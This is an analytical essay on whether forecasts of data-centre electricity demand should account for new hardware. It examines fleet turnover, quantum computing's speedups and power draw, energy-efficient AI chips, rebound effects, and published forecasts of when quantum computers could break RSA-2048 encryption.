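If accelerators last five years, the entire 2030 fleet will have been retired by the end of 2035. The fleet will then consist of machines shipped from 2031 to 2035, which nobody has ordered yet. If a new architecture takes over all sales by January 2031, it will make up the whole fleet by the end of the forecast.

If AI servers still use 55% of data-centre electricity by then, total use would fall by 27.5% if all of them used half the power, and by 49.5% if they used a tenth. Both falls are larger than the 20% between the Berkeley reference case and its lower bound. The IEA's range for 2035 is wider. The same percentages would reduce its central projection for the world from about 1,200 TWh to roughly 870 and 605 TWh. The half-power result is within the IEA's range only because the Headwinds Case, in which AI spreads slowly, goes down to 700 TWh. The IEA did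 not choose that figure with new hardware in mind.

The stages of adoption also give less reason to exclude new architectures from a forecast to 2035. If designers start work on a chip in 2027, take three years to reach tape-out and another 18 months to reach volume, they finish in mid-2031. That leaves more than four years of sales before the end of 2035. If someone builds a new factory only after tape-out, full output comes between about 2033 and 2035, which may be too late to replace most of the fleet. A forecaster could still defend the exclusion for 2035, but would need evidence about particular technologies, such as whether existing factories can make them, because the age of the installed base is no longer enough to justify it.

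The time needed to replace installed accelerators does not justify leaving new architectures out of a forecast for 2050. Even if the last buyers did not switch to a new architecture until January 2046, it could still account for every accelerator running at the end of 2050. Excluding such architectures from EIA's long-term outlook therefore depends on a judgement that none will arrive in the next two decades, or that any that do will have little effect on demand.

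Even for ordinary hardware, forecasters treat more distant years as less certain. Presenting the 2024 study by Shehabi and colleagues in January 2025, Sarah Smith noted that a forecast of three to four years can rely on chip orders and data centres under construction, while longer ones are "much more speculative". Forecasters can safely leave out a new architecture that replaces existing machines over those three to four years. Leaving it out is also reasonable over five years, unless the new machine is extremely efficient and takes over the market almost at once. Around ten years ahead, the machines already in use no longer do much to delay the effect on total demand.

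### Chips and power plants

Many people use these forecasts to make decisions about equipment that lasts much longer than a chip. A gas-fired power plant commonly runs for 30 years or more, and a transmission line for 40 or more. Utilities often plan 15 to 20 years ahead, which is three or four lifetimes of an AI server.

If a utility orders a gas plant in 2026 to supply data centres and construction takes five years, the plant will open in 2031, after a 2030 forecast ends. If the plant runs for 30 years, data-centre operators will replace their AI servers about six times while it is in service. The forecast may be right about the demand that justified the order, but the plant's owner also needs to know whether demand will last into the 2040s and 2050s, and who pays if it doesn't.

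Other customers may use some of the spare power. Smith and colleagues compared their reference case with a national forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. The comparison implies that electricity use outside data centres will grow by 926 TWh between 2024 and 2030, about twice the growth from data centres. If that happens, the roughly 160 TWh freed by 2030 by a machine using a tenth of the power would be a sixth of that growth. A power plant on a well-connected grid could sell to those other customers, but a line built to a single remote data centre could not easily serve anyone else. The line's owner therefore depends on the hardware in that building for far longer than a five-year forecast covers.

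## What quantum and other new hardware would do to demand

The time it takes to replace old machines limits how much new hardware can change demand. Whether demand rises or falls depends on which work the new machines can do and how much more computing people buy because of them. A quantum computer differs greatly from a more efficient AI chip in both respects.

### What quantum computers are faster at

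Each operation on a quantum computer is far slower than one on an ordinary chip, so a quantum computer can outperform an ordinary one only on problems for which someone has found a quantum algorithm with far fewer steps. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report on a workshop of the US National Quantum Initiative, describes faster operations as unlikely with current quantum technology.

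The speedup from quantum computing varies a lot between problems. It is very large for factoring and molecular simulation, because the time an ordinary computer needs grows much faster with problem size than the time a quantum computer needs. For searching an unsorted list, Grover's algorithm gives a smaller, quadratic speedup. A search that takes an ordinary computer a trillion steps takes a quantum computer about a million. Many proposals for optimization and machine learning rely on this smaller speedup.

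In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) examined which of these gains would matter in practice. All three did the work at Microsoft, which is developing quantum computers, so they had little reason to be pessimistic. They compared a hypothetical quantum computer that might exist in the coming decades with a single custom chip that has as many transistors as Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. The quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits, takes 10 microseconds per operation, can operate on all its qubits at once and can connect any two of them directly.

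The quantum machine takes 200 sequential steps, or 2 milliseconds, to multiply two 16-bit numbers. Each multiplier occupies about 474 logical qubits, most of them in "factories" that prepare special quantum states that the calculation uses up. Only 21 multipliers therefore fit in the machine, and together they do 10,500 multiplications a second, compared with 550 trillion for the custom chip.

Input and output are also slow. If each bit takes one quantum operation, the quantum computer can read or write 1 gigabit a second, compared with 10,000 gigabits for the GPU. The language model DeepSeek-V3 has about 685 billion parameters. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the GPU could read them all in about a second, but the quantum computer would need three hours. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will be practical for heavy calculations on small amounts of data. Even an exponential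 speedup can disappear if the machine has to load a large database first or write out a long answer.

### A crossover worked by hand

Because a quantum computer is slow per step but needs fewer steps, it overtakes an ordinary computer only on problems above a certain size. Suppose a search has to evaluate some function many times, and each evaluation is a single 16-bit multiplication. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer needs *N* evaluations where the ordinary chip needs *N*². Their running times in seconds are

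ordinary chip: N² / (5.5 × 10¹⁴)

quantum computer: N / 10,500

The two are equal when

N = (5.5 × 10¹⁴) / 10,500 ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁰.

At that size, both machines run for about 5 million seconds, or 58 days. On any smaller problem, the ordinary chip finishes first.

Hoefler and colleagues considered a crossover useful only if it came within a million seconds, or about 12 days. To meet that limit, each evaluation could contain only a fifth of a multiplication, which is impossible. Larger speedups leave much more room:

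| Speedup | Evaluations at the crossover | Multiplications allowed per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 52 billion | 0.2 |
| Cubic | 229,000 | 45,800 |
| Quartic | 3,700 | 2.8 million |

The paper's limit for simple logical operations with a quadratic speedup is 68 per evaluation, still too few for a useful function. Even that limit may be too high, because the paper gives two quantum speeds for these operations, one ten times the other, and at the slower speed not even one operation would fit.

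Researchers have concluded that quadratic speedups are not enough, which rules out current quantum methods for weather simulation, much of machine learning and several approaches to drug design. Chemistry, materials science and code-breaking remain promising because quantum methods offer exponential speedups there.

Hoefler and colleagues expect this conclusion to survive hardware improvements of several orders of magnitude. Their formula only partly supports this. With a quadratic speedup, the crossover time falls with the square of the quantum computer's speed, so a machine 100 times as fast could perform up to about 2,000 multiplications per evaluation. That limit assumes a comparison with one chip. If 1,000 chips share the work, the limit falls to two, and xAI's Colossus already had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

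The result also assumes that the GPU can do many operations at once. If each step had to wait for the one before, the GPU would run about 100,000 times slower. Hoefler and colleagues accept this but calculate that even then the function could contain only several thousand operations, and they consider such a case extremely unrealistic.

### Newer results on machine learning

Later work has mostly confirmed that the crossover is far away. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) includes runtime estimates for quantum walks, the quantum counterpart of the random walks used in many simulations. In one comparison, even under optimistic hardware assumptions, the quantum method becomes faster than the classical one only for computations that run for about 1,000 years.

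Neural networks matter most for electricity demand, and *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina et al., 2025) surveys the quantum algorithms that might help with them. It puts the quantum computer's disadvantage at a factor of 10¹³. Slower operations account for a factor of about 1,000, error correction adds a factor of 100, and GPUs can run 100 million times as many operations in parallel for the same money. With a quadratic speedup, a quantum computer would break even only on problems that take a classical computer 10²⁶ steps. This disadvantage is larger than the factor of 52 billion above mainly because the paper compares machines by price instead of chip by chip.

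Neural networks mainly multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with *N* rows and *N* columns takes about *N*³ operations with the usual method and could take roughly *N*² with a quantum method. With a slowdown of 10¹³, the quantum method would be faster only if *N* exceeded 10¹³, even ignoring the extra computation needed for precision. The corresponding dimension in Llama 3 405B, a large language model from Meta, is less than 17,000. Quantum search could also help developers choose a network's settings, but only if they had about 10²⁴ combinations to try. The largest such search that Gundlach and colleagues know of had several hundred.

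They do find exceptions, such as sorting a huge dataset into clusters, where the speedup could be exponential. But that speedup requires data that falls into clear clusters and a computer with quantum random access memory (QRAM), a still undeveloped technology that would let it look up many stored items in superposition.

Another proposal is to turn the training of a neural network into one large set of linear equations and solve it on a quantum computer. In theory, the running time barely grows with the number of parameters. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues included the time needed to load the data, correct errors and read out the result in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (2026). They found that the quantum computer would be faster only for networks with more than 10²⁰ parameters, about 150 million times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Training a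 network that large would take more than 10¹⁹ seconds, over 20 times the age of the universe. The true crossover could be lower, because Wolf and colleagues had to use an older method to solve the equations. Nobody has published a detailed hardware estimate for the better method.

The strongest result on the other side is *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026), which proves that a small quantum computer can classify huge datasets by processing samples as they arrive, while an ordinary machine would have to be exponentially larger to predict as well. The method needs no QRAM and produces a compact model that ordinary computers can use. This weakens the rule that quantum computers suit only small data. But the main advantage is in the size of the machine, which does not establish that the quantum computer would finish sooner or use less electricity on a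 real workload. The result also concerns classification and data compression, which are very different tasks from running a large language model.

### How much work could move

AI servers account for 55% of US data-centre electricity in the Berkeley reference case for 2030. If the results on matrix multiplication hold, nearly all of that work will stay on ordinary chips. Much of the work of conventional servers, such as serving websites and searching databases, is also poorly suited to quantum computers because it involves moving a lot of data.

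Quantum computers would have to cut demand by 128 TWh to bring the reference case of 649 TWh down to the bottom of the Berkeley range. Even if they used no electricity themselves, this would require a fifth of all data-centre electricity to go to problems that suit them. If the share were 1%, they could save at most 6.5 TWh.

The saving in ordinary computing could be close to zero, because quantum computers are best suited to problems that ordinary computers can't solve at all. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (Hoefler and Troyer, 2026) describes a future machine designed for two applications, breaking common encryption and simulating molecules too complex for ordinary computers. No data centre is factoring 2048-bit encryption keys today, so a quantum computer that did this would not replace any servers. In chemistry, scientists might drop some of the approximate simulations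 they run on ordinary computers, but they might also run more of them to follow up the new results.

A quantum computer seems more likely to add to a data centre's hardware than to replace any of it. Hoefler and Troyer expect it to work as an accelerator attached to ordinary computers in the cloud, and correcting its errors would take as much processing as a supercomputer provides. In a 2026 report on quantum computing and energy, S&P Global also expects quantum computing's early impact to be "targeted and complementary", without replacing AI or high-performance computing.

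In a survey that S&P Global cites, companies named training machine-learning models and running them faster as the top two applications of quantum computing, although the evidence is weakest for these uses. Companies might still buy quantum machines for them, which would add to electricity demand even if the machines performed worse than expected.

### How much electricity a quantum computer would use

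The best-known estimate is for a machine that breaks RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. Parker and Vermeer (2023), in *Estimating the Energy Requirements to Operate a Cryptanalytically Relevant Quantum Computer*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, multiplied three quantities:

energy = running time × number of physical qubits × power per qubit

They took the first two figures, 7.1 hours and 20 million qubits, from a published estimate. They found no estimates of power per qubit, so they made one. Google's Sycamore quantum computer drew about 26 kW, nearly all of it for refrigeration. IBM was planning a refrigerator that could hold 4,158 qubits, and dividing 26 kW by that number gives 6.25 watts per qubit. At that rate, the machine would draw 125 MW and use 890 MWh to break one key. The electricity would cost $64,000.

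Parker and Vermeer call this extremely rough. Larger refrigerators might lower the power per qubit, while the computing needed for error correction, which they left out, would raise it. Since then, researchers have found ways to break the same encryption with far fewer qubits. The table applies the 6.25 watts to their newer estimates, although the new designs may need different amounts of power per qubit:

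| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Power | Energy per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vermeer | 20 million | 7.1 hours | 125 MW | 890 MWh |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), fast version | 1 million | 8 hours | 6.3 MW | 50 MWh |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, small version | 100,000 | 1 month | 0.6 MW | 450 MWh |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.14 MW | 11 MWh |

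The bottom row relies on cat qubits, a design that resists one of the two main kinds of error. If that resistance lasts only about an hour, the number of qubits needed roughly doubles.

Power per qubit is just as uncertain. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (Santos, Nath and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a machine with a million spin qubits, which store information in the spin of single electrons, would draw about 100 kW, or 0.1 watts per qubit. This estimate depends on electronics inside the refrigerator that let up to 500 control connections share one signal source. Without sharing, the control instruments alone would draw about 15 MW. The estimate comes from a model of a machine that nobody has built, and some of the paper's authors work at Quobly, a company that develops spin qubits.

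*A Carbon-Aware Quantum Computing Framework for LCA-Driven Sustainability in Quantum Cloud Services* (2026) scales up a laboratory experiment with one error-corrected qubit and estimates that only 100 logical qubits would draw 112.6 kW, including 64 kW for the refrigerators' compressors and 43 kW for error-correction electronics. *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) notes that design choices can change the estimated power of a full machine a thousandfold, and that no hardware paper reports how much power it takes to reduce errors by a given amount.

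Energy use has been measured only on small quantum computers. On a test problem with no practical use, the Sycamore quantum computer used 420 watt-hours, while the Summit supercomputer used 21.1 MWh, about 50,000 times as much. This ratio is a poor guide to useful work, because useful calculations are much longer and error handling takes a lot of energy. *Estimating The Energy Consumption of Quantum Computing from A Full System Aspect* (2026) finds that error handling dominates the energy use of today's quantum workloads.

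Prices also limit the power a commercial machine can draw. Hoefler and Troyer aim for a price of $1,000 an hour, with 40% of it covering running costs. At the electricity price RAND used, $400 an hour buys 5.6 MW. The 125 MW machine would cost about $9,000 an hour in electricity alone, so a government might run one, but few companies would rent it.

A 5.6 MW machine that ran all year would use 0.049 TWh. About 130 of them would raise the Berkeley reference case by 1%, and about 4,000 would push it above the top of the range. At Hoefler and Troyer's target price of $20 million each, the 4,000 would cost $80 billion. If each machine drew only 100 kW, it would take about 220,000 to exceed the top of the range. Quantum computers could one day be a large load at particular sites, but they are unlikely to change a national total much unless people find many more uses for them.

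### Chips that do the same arithmetic with less energy

New chips for neural networks could affect far more electricity, because they would do work that data centres already do in huge amounts. Their developers often aim to make multiplication cheaper, but multiplication is only part of the energy an AI server uses. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, compare the energy used at different levels, in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule:

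| What the figure covers | Energy |
|---|---|
| One switch of a modern transistor | 0.00003–0.00005 pJ |
| One multiplication and addition in digital logic | 0.1–5 pJ |
| One operation in a complete GPU or TPU system | 10–100 pJ |
| Target for new, non-digital hardware | 0.001–0.1 pJ |

Fetching a single number from memory can take hundreds of picojoules (pJ), and cooling and power conversion multiply the total by about 1.1 to 1.5. A hypothetical system might use 20 pJ per operation, with 2 pJ for arithmetic and 18 pJ for moving data. Cutting the arithmetic energy by a factor of 100 lowers the total only to 18.02 pJ, a saving of 10%. If the new chip also halves the energy for moving data, the total falls to about 9 pJ, a saving of 55%.

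Analog in-memory chips can reduce both uses of energy, because they store a network's parameters in the same cells that do the multiplying. Their converters use some of the energy saved. An array with *N* rows and *N* columns does *N*² multiplications with about 2*N* conversions. If each conversion took 1 pJ (another invented figure), the converters would add 0.125 pJ per multiplication in a 16 by 16 array, but only 0.008 pJ in a 256 by 256 array. However, keeping the result accurate becomes harder as the array grows.

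Mamaluy and colleagues, most of whom work at Sandia National Laboratories, calculate that an analog cell with two transistors and one capacitor could reach their target. That figure covers only the cell, so comparing it with the 10 to 100 pJ of a complete GPU system would exaggerate the gain. The new chip would also need converters, memory and cooling. They rely on simulations and estimates, and report no measurement of a finished AI chip running a real model.

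The efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. Colossus had a top speed of 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second and needed 0.3 GW of power, or 1.5 pJ per operation, well below 10 to 100 pJ. Part of the difference may arise because computers rarely reach their top speed in practice. Still, a chip that hit the target would be 100 to 10,000 times as efficient as the systems in the table but only about 15 to 1,500 times as efficient as Colossus at its top speed.

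The forecast will also already include some of any efficiency gain. Mamaluy and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy roadmap that aims for a hundredfold improvement in energy efficiency over ten years. At the historical rate that Pilz and colleagues found for AI supercomputers, a factor of 1.34 a year, efficiency would improve about 19-fold in that time, so new hardware would have to supply only the remaining factor of about five.

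Photonic chips need similar accounting that includes their lasers, electronic memory and converters. Neuromorphic chips save energy by keeping parts of the chip idle until a signal arrives, so the saving depends on how often the workload leaves those parts idle. Mamaluy and colleagues consider existing neuromorphic chips suitable for some low-power tasks but too slow for training large models.

Thermodynamic chips use the natural noise in a circuit to generate random samples, which some AI methods need in large numbers. Reversible chips are designed to recover energy instead of releasing it as heat. They also avoid erasing information, because each erased bit must release a minimum amount of heat. That minimum is roughly 10,000 times smaller than the energy of one transistor switch, so it contributes little to the inefficiency of today's chips. Recovering the rest of the energy usually requires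 running the circuit more slowly, so operators would need more chips for the same work.

For all of these designs, a forecaster needs to know how much electricity a complete server uses to do useful work, compared with a current GPU server doing the same work equally well. Until someone outside the company has measured the whole system, a developer's figure for the multiplier alone is at best an upper limit on the saving.

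### Rebound

Even a reliable measurement of efficiency does not settle what happens to demand. If the energy per operation falls by a factor *k* and the number of operations rises by a factor *g*, then

new electricity use = old electricity use × g / k.

Demand falls if *g* is smaller than *k* and rises if it is larger. For example, suppose a chip that uses a tenth of the energy replaces every AI server in the Berkeley reference case, which could not happen by 2030. The other 45% of electricity use stays the same, including cooling for simplicity:

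| Growth in AI operations because of the new chip | Total electricity use |
|---|---|
| None | 328 TWh |
| 5 times | 471 TWh |
| 10 times | 649 TWh |
| 20 times | 1,006 TWh |

The total stays within the Berkeley range of 521 to 843 TWh only if use grows by a factor of about 6 to 15.

Whether such growth is plausible depends on what limits the use of AI. If price limits it, the rebound may be small, because electricity is only part of the cost of computing. If electricity makes up 15% of the cost of an operation, for example, cutting energy use tenfold lowers the cost by 13.5%, which seems unlikely to make customers buy ten times as much. A chip that was also much cheaper to make would have a larger effect.

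If grid power is the limit, the rebound could be complete, leaving electricity use unchanged. An operator with a 100 MW connection and a queue of customers could use the new chip to install ten times as much computing capacity and still draw 100 MW.

AI use can grow fast enough to offset very large efficiency gains. The IEA's figures imply that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so unless AI's total electricity use also fell, the number of tasks grew at least that fast. Not all of this growth was rebound. People also used more AI because the models improved, and some of that growth would have happened with less efficient hardware.

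### When the direction is unknown

New hardware could raise or lower demand, which is a reasonable but imperfect reason to leave the central figure unchanged. The two effects cancel out in the average only if probability times size is the same for both, as in the earlier example of a 4% chance of halving and a 2% chance of doubling. A 10% chance of a break, split equally between halving and doubling, would raise the average by about 16 TWh.

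The argument fails for the range, because effects in opposite directions both make it wider. Suppose that without a break, outcomes have a standard deviation σ, a measure of how far they typically fall from the average. A break has probability *b* and moves demand up or down by *d*, with equal chances. If the other uncertainties stay the same, then

new standard deviation = √(σ² + b × d²).

The direction of the change doesn't matter, because the formula squares *d*. Suppose σ is 80 TWh (an invented figure) and there is a 10% chance that a new AI chip changes demand by 180 TWh, with an increase and a decrease equally likely. A change of that size is about what would happen if AI servers used 50% more or 50% less electricity. The average stays the same, but the standard deviation rises by more than a fifth, to 98 TWh.

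Quantum computers would have much less effect on the range. Even if they were certain to arrive in time and moved demand by 5 TWh in an unknown direction, the standard deviation would rise only from 80 to 80.2 TWh.

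## How well the arrival of quantum computing can be forecast

Smith and colleagues left breakthroughs out of the Berkeley scenarios because they considered any numbers for them speculative. Quantum computing would probably change national electricity use very little, but it is a good test of whether such numbers are speculative. Researchers have published dates and probabilities for years because security planners want to know when a quantum computer will break today's encryption, and one early forecast is now old enough to check.

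### An extrapolation from 2020

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, collected published specifications of quantum computers from 2003 to 2020. The number of physical qubits was available for 52 data points, and 40 of these also had an error rate, the chance that a two-qubit operation goes wrong.

Neither number shows progress by itself, so they combined the two into an index, the "generalized logical qubit", which estimates how many logical qubits a machine could support. A machine too small to support even one gets a fraction. For an error rate *p*, the number of physical qubits needed for one point on the index is

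(4 × log(√10 × p / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01 / p) + 1)².

Here 0.01 is roughly the threshold below which error correction starts to help, and 10⁻¹⁸ is the target error rate for the logical qubit. At an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives (4 × 15.5 + 1)² = 3,969 physical qubits. At 0.01% it gives 900, so reducing the error rate can raise the index as much as adding qubits.

Sevilla and Riedel set the threshold for proof-of-concept fault tolerance, where error correction works well enough for long calculations, at one point and the threshold for factoring RSA-2048 at 4,100 points. For the forecast, they used only superconducting machines, the type with the most data. They fitted one exponential trend to record qubit counts and another to record error rates, extended both, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

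Their 90% range for fault tolerance ran from early 2026 to early 2033, with a median of early 2030. For RSA-2048 it ran from mid-2039 to mid-2058, with a median of early 2050. They therefore gave each event less than a 5% chance of happening before its range began. (The paper's closing summary gives 2024 for fault tolerance, which conflicts with its abstract and results.)

These dates were based on little data, with a typical resample containing 11 record qubit counts and only six record error rates. Sevilla and Riedel thought the model was optimistic, partly because it assumed that error rates would keep falling exponentially, and they did not adopt its ranges as their own. But when they used only data from 2014 onwards, the early end of the forecast moved much closer to the present.

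They also tested the method by predicting the records of 2016 to 2019 from earlier data. One of the ten results fell outside its 90% interval, as expected from a sound method. But the tests shared much of their data, so they amount to far fewer than ten independent checks.

### What engineers had shown by the end of 2025

Whether fault tolerance arrived before 2026 depends on the definition, but it did not arrive by Sevilla and Riedel's index. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits, so even at an error rate of 0.1% it would score less than 0.03. IBM's Condor, one of the largest superconducting chips, has 1,121 qubits and would score 0.28 at the same error rate. Condor would need an error rate of about 0.015% to reach one point.

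A looser definition gives the opposite answer. Ivezic (2026), in a review of the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, notes that Google engineers used Willow to store a logical qubit that survived more than twice as long as the chip's best physical qubit. The experiment showed that error correction can remove more errors than it introduces. If that counts as proof of concept, then an event with a stated chance of less than 5% had happened.

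The index is the fairer test because Sevilla and Riedel stated it in advance and Willow's result concerned storing information, not running a long calculation. Gershteyn and Alber wrote in *Quantum Horizon* (June 2026) that the fault-tolerant hardware needed for code-breaking did not yet exist. They also reported that other types of machine had reached 48 and 96 logical qubits, but these are still too few and too unreliable for that task.

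Sevilla and Riedel gave fault-tolerant quantum computing a 5% chance of arriving before 2026, and it did not arrive. This is only weak evidence for their forecast, because someone who had given it a 30% chance would also have expected it not to arrive. The outcome had a 95% chance under the first forecast and a 70% chance under the second, so it favours Sevilla and Riedel by a factor of only about 1.4. Nobody can yet check their statement about 2039, which now looks less secure for a reason unrelated to hardware.

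### A shrinking target

In 2012, researchers estimated that breaking an RSA-2048 key would take a billion physical qubits, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered it to under a million, with a running time of less than a week.

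Gidney assumed the same hardware as in 2019, a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its nearest neighbours, with an error rate of 0.1%. The whole reduction came from better algorithms and error correction. Earlier methods did arithmetic on numbers as long as the key. In 2024, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to work with the remainders from division by many small primes, so the quantum computer only had to hold short numbers. This cut the number of logical qubits to about a sixth but required roughly 1,000 times as many of the most demanding operations. Gidney reduced the number of these operations more than a hundredfold, packed idle logical qubits closer together, and used less space to prepare the special states that the calculation consumes.

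Sevilla and Riedel's threshold of 4,100 points corresponds to about 16 million physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1%. Gidney estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than about 1 million. Even if hardware had followed Sevilla and Riedel's trend lines exactly, a machine could break RSA-2048 long before it reached 4,100 points.

A simple calculation shows how much this can change a date. If a machine has *N* qubits today, the task needs *R*, and the number of qubits doubles every *d* years, the wait is

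years = d × log₂(R / N).

If quantum computers have 1,100 qubits in 2026 and that number doubles every two years, they would reach 100,000 qubits in 2039, a million in 2046 and 20 million in 2054. The same hardware trend therefore gives dates up to 15 years apart, depending on which qubit count is the target.

If the requirement also halves every *h* years, the wait becomes

years = log₂(R / N) / (1/d + 1/h).

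If the requirement starts at one million qubits and halves every five years, the date moves from 2046 to 2040. These dates assume that the error rate is low enough and that a machine works as soon as it has enough qubits. Gershteyn and Alber allow another 2 to 12 years for engineers to turn the raw qubits into a working machine.

A forecaster could extrapolate the requirement too, but it is unclear how far it can fall. From 2012 to 2025 it halved about every 1.3 years. Gershteyn and Alber assume that it will halve only every 4 to 20 years, which is a sharp slowdown. The estimates published in 2026 give some support for that caution, because they reach lower numbers partly by assuming hardware that is harder to build:

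| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Main hardware assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, links to nearest neighbours, 0.1% error rate |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as in 2019 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | 139,000 | 1 week | 0.1% error rate, links between distant qubits |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits that never suffer one of the two main kinds of error |

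*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), by researchers at Google and elsewhere, points out that the Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, not all of them nearby. Nobody has shown such connections in superconducting chips, and the design also lacks efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred. The Google researchers think that a flat chip with half a million qubits may be easier to build than a smaller one with more complicated wiring. Google builds flat chips, so it has a stake in that judgement, but the objection is specific enough for other engineers to check.

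Machines that use atoms as qubits can connect distant qubits more easily, but they are slower. At the cycle time of a typical trapped-ion machine, the Pinnacle design would need 2.7 million qubits to finish in a month. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) estimates that decoding the denser error-correcting codes takes 30 to 100 milliseconds and recommends planning for several hundred thousand qubits. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports a lower estimate of 10,000 qubits from the California company Oratomic.

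Further reductions in the number of qubits required may come at a different pace and from different people. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) models how AI could speed up the work and finds that the earliest arrival dates depend more on AI continuing to reduce that number than on AI helping engineers build qubits faster. Algorithms can improve suddenly and without new factories, so past hardware progress gives little warning of such a change.

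### Experts, forecasting platforms and companies

Experts can, at least in principle, take both trends into account. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 of them on behalf of the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. They asked how likely someone was to build a quantum computer able to factor RSA-2048 within 24 hours. The average answer was 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15.

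Experts chose from broad bands of probability, including one from 30% to 70%, so Mosca and Piani averaged the bottoms of the bands to get the low end of each range and the tops to get the high end. The experts disagreed much more than these ranges suggest. Ivezic reports that six of them put the chance within ten years above 70%, while seven put it at 5% or less.

The averages have also moved quickly. A year earlier, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gave 19–34% for the next ten years. Some of the increase may reflect changes in who answered, since the panel shrank from 37 experts in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in the latest survey. The latest survey also closed before the 2026 estimates of qubit requirements came out. The surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than those that followed, so expert opinion has not moved steadily in one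 direction.

The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca and Piani both work for evolutionQ, which sells products that protect against quantum attacks. Ivezic criticises the survey because its panel is small and includes no one based in China, but he runs a quantum security consultancy and promotes his own method of tracking progress. Both businesses benefit from forecasts of an early date, though this doesn't make their numbers wrong.

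Gershteyn and Alber, who work at biomedical and AI organisations, forecast when quantum computers could break the digital signatures used by Bitcoin and Ethereum. They combined expert surveys with a model of hardware growth, falling requirements and engineering delays, and put the chance at about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The surveys centre on 2038 to 2040 and the hardware model on about 2052, so the combined forecast has two peaks. Its median, near 2046, falls in the less likely years between them.

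They gave the surveys and the model equal weight because they had no good reason to prefer either. Raising the surveys' weight from 25% to 75% raises the estimated chance that quantum computing arrives by 2035 from 8% to 24%. They publish that range to show how much the estimate depends on a weighting that can't be determined from the data.

Forecasting platforms combine predictions from many people, most of whom have no product to sell. In January 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)* was April 2039. By the end of June 2025, soon after Gidney's paper, the median had moved to March 2035, and by June 2026 it was July 2034. But the question is about factoring any of the published RSA challenge numbers. The smallest has 100 decimal digits, compared with 617 for RSA-2048, so it could be factored much earlier than RSA-2048.

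In an undated copy, Manifold's prediction market *In what year will a quantum computer factor the RSA-2048 challenge number* gave a 32% chance that this would happen by 2034 and another 26% for 2035 to 2039. Only 22 traders had taken part, so a few people could have moved the price a long way.

Companies mostly give earlier dates. IBM plans a large fault-tolerant quantum computer by 2029, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How to Prepare Your Organization for Q-Day*. Niccolo De Masi, who runs the quantum computer maker IonQ, expects machines to break encryption by the end of the current US administration, in January 2029. Both companies need customers and investors, and IBM's date is a target for its own engineers rather than an estimate of probability.

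Google has urged organisations to have new encryption ready by 2029, as a precaution rather than a forecast. Attackers can store encrypted data and read it later, so a secret that must stay safe for ten years needs protection well before a code-breaking machine is likely. In Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the deadline wise because such machines could plausibly exist by then. That possibility is enough to justify security planning, but a capacity forecast also needs an estimate of how likely it is.

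DARPA, the US military's research agency, is checking company plans in its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computing is worth more than it costs. In October 2026, two companies were in Stage A, where they describe a concept; seven were in Stage B, where they plan the research; and six were in Stage C, where government teams test whether the machine can be built and will work as intended. DARPA judges it "more likely than not" that at least one company will succeed by 2033.

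DARPA doesn't sell quantum computers, and it has said that all of the companies may fail. But it can pay a company up to $300 million in Stage C, so it has some interest in showing that the programme was worthwhile. Its judgement is still better evidence than a company's sales plan, because its reviewers examine designs and risks that outsiders rarely see.

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
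| Sevilla and Riedel | Superconducting machine able to factor RSA-2048 | Under 5% before 2039, median early 2050 |
| Gershteyn and Alber | Breaking Bitcoin's signatures | 8–24% by 2035, about 60% by 2050 |
| Mosca and Piani | Factoring RSA-2048 within 24 hours | 28–49% within ten years |
| Manifold | Factoring RSA-2048 | 32% by 2034, 58% by 2039 |
| Metaculus | Factoring any RSA challenge number | Median July 2034 |
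| DARPA | Industrially useful machine | Over 50% by 2033 |

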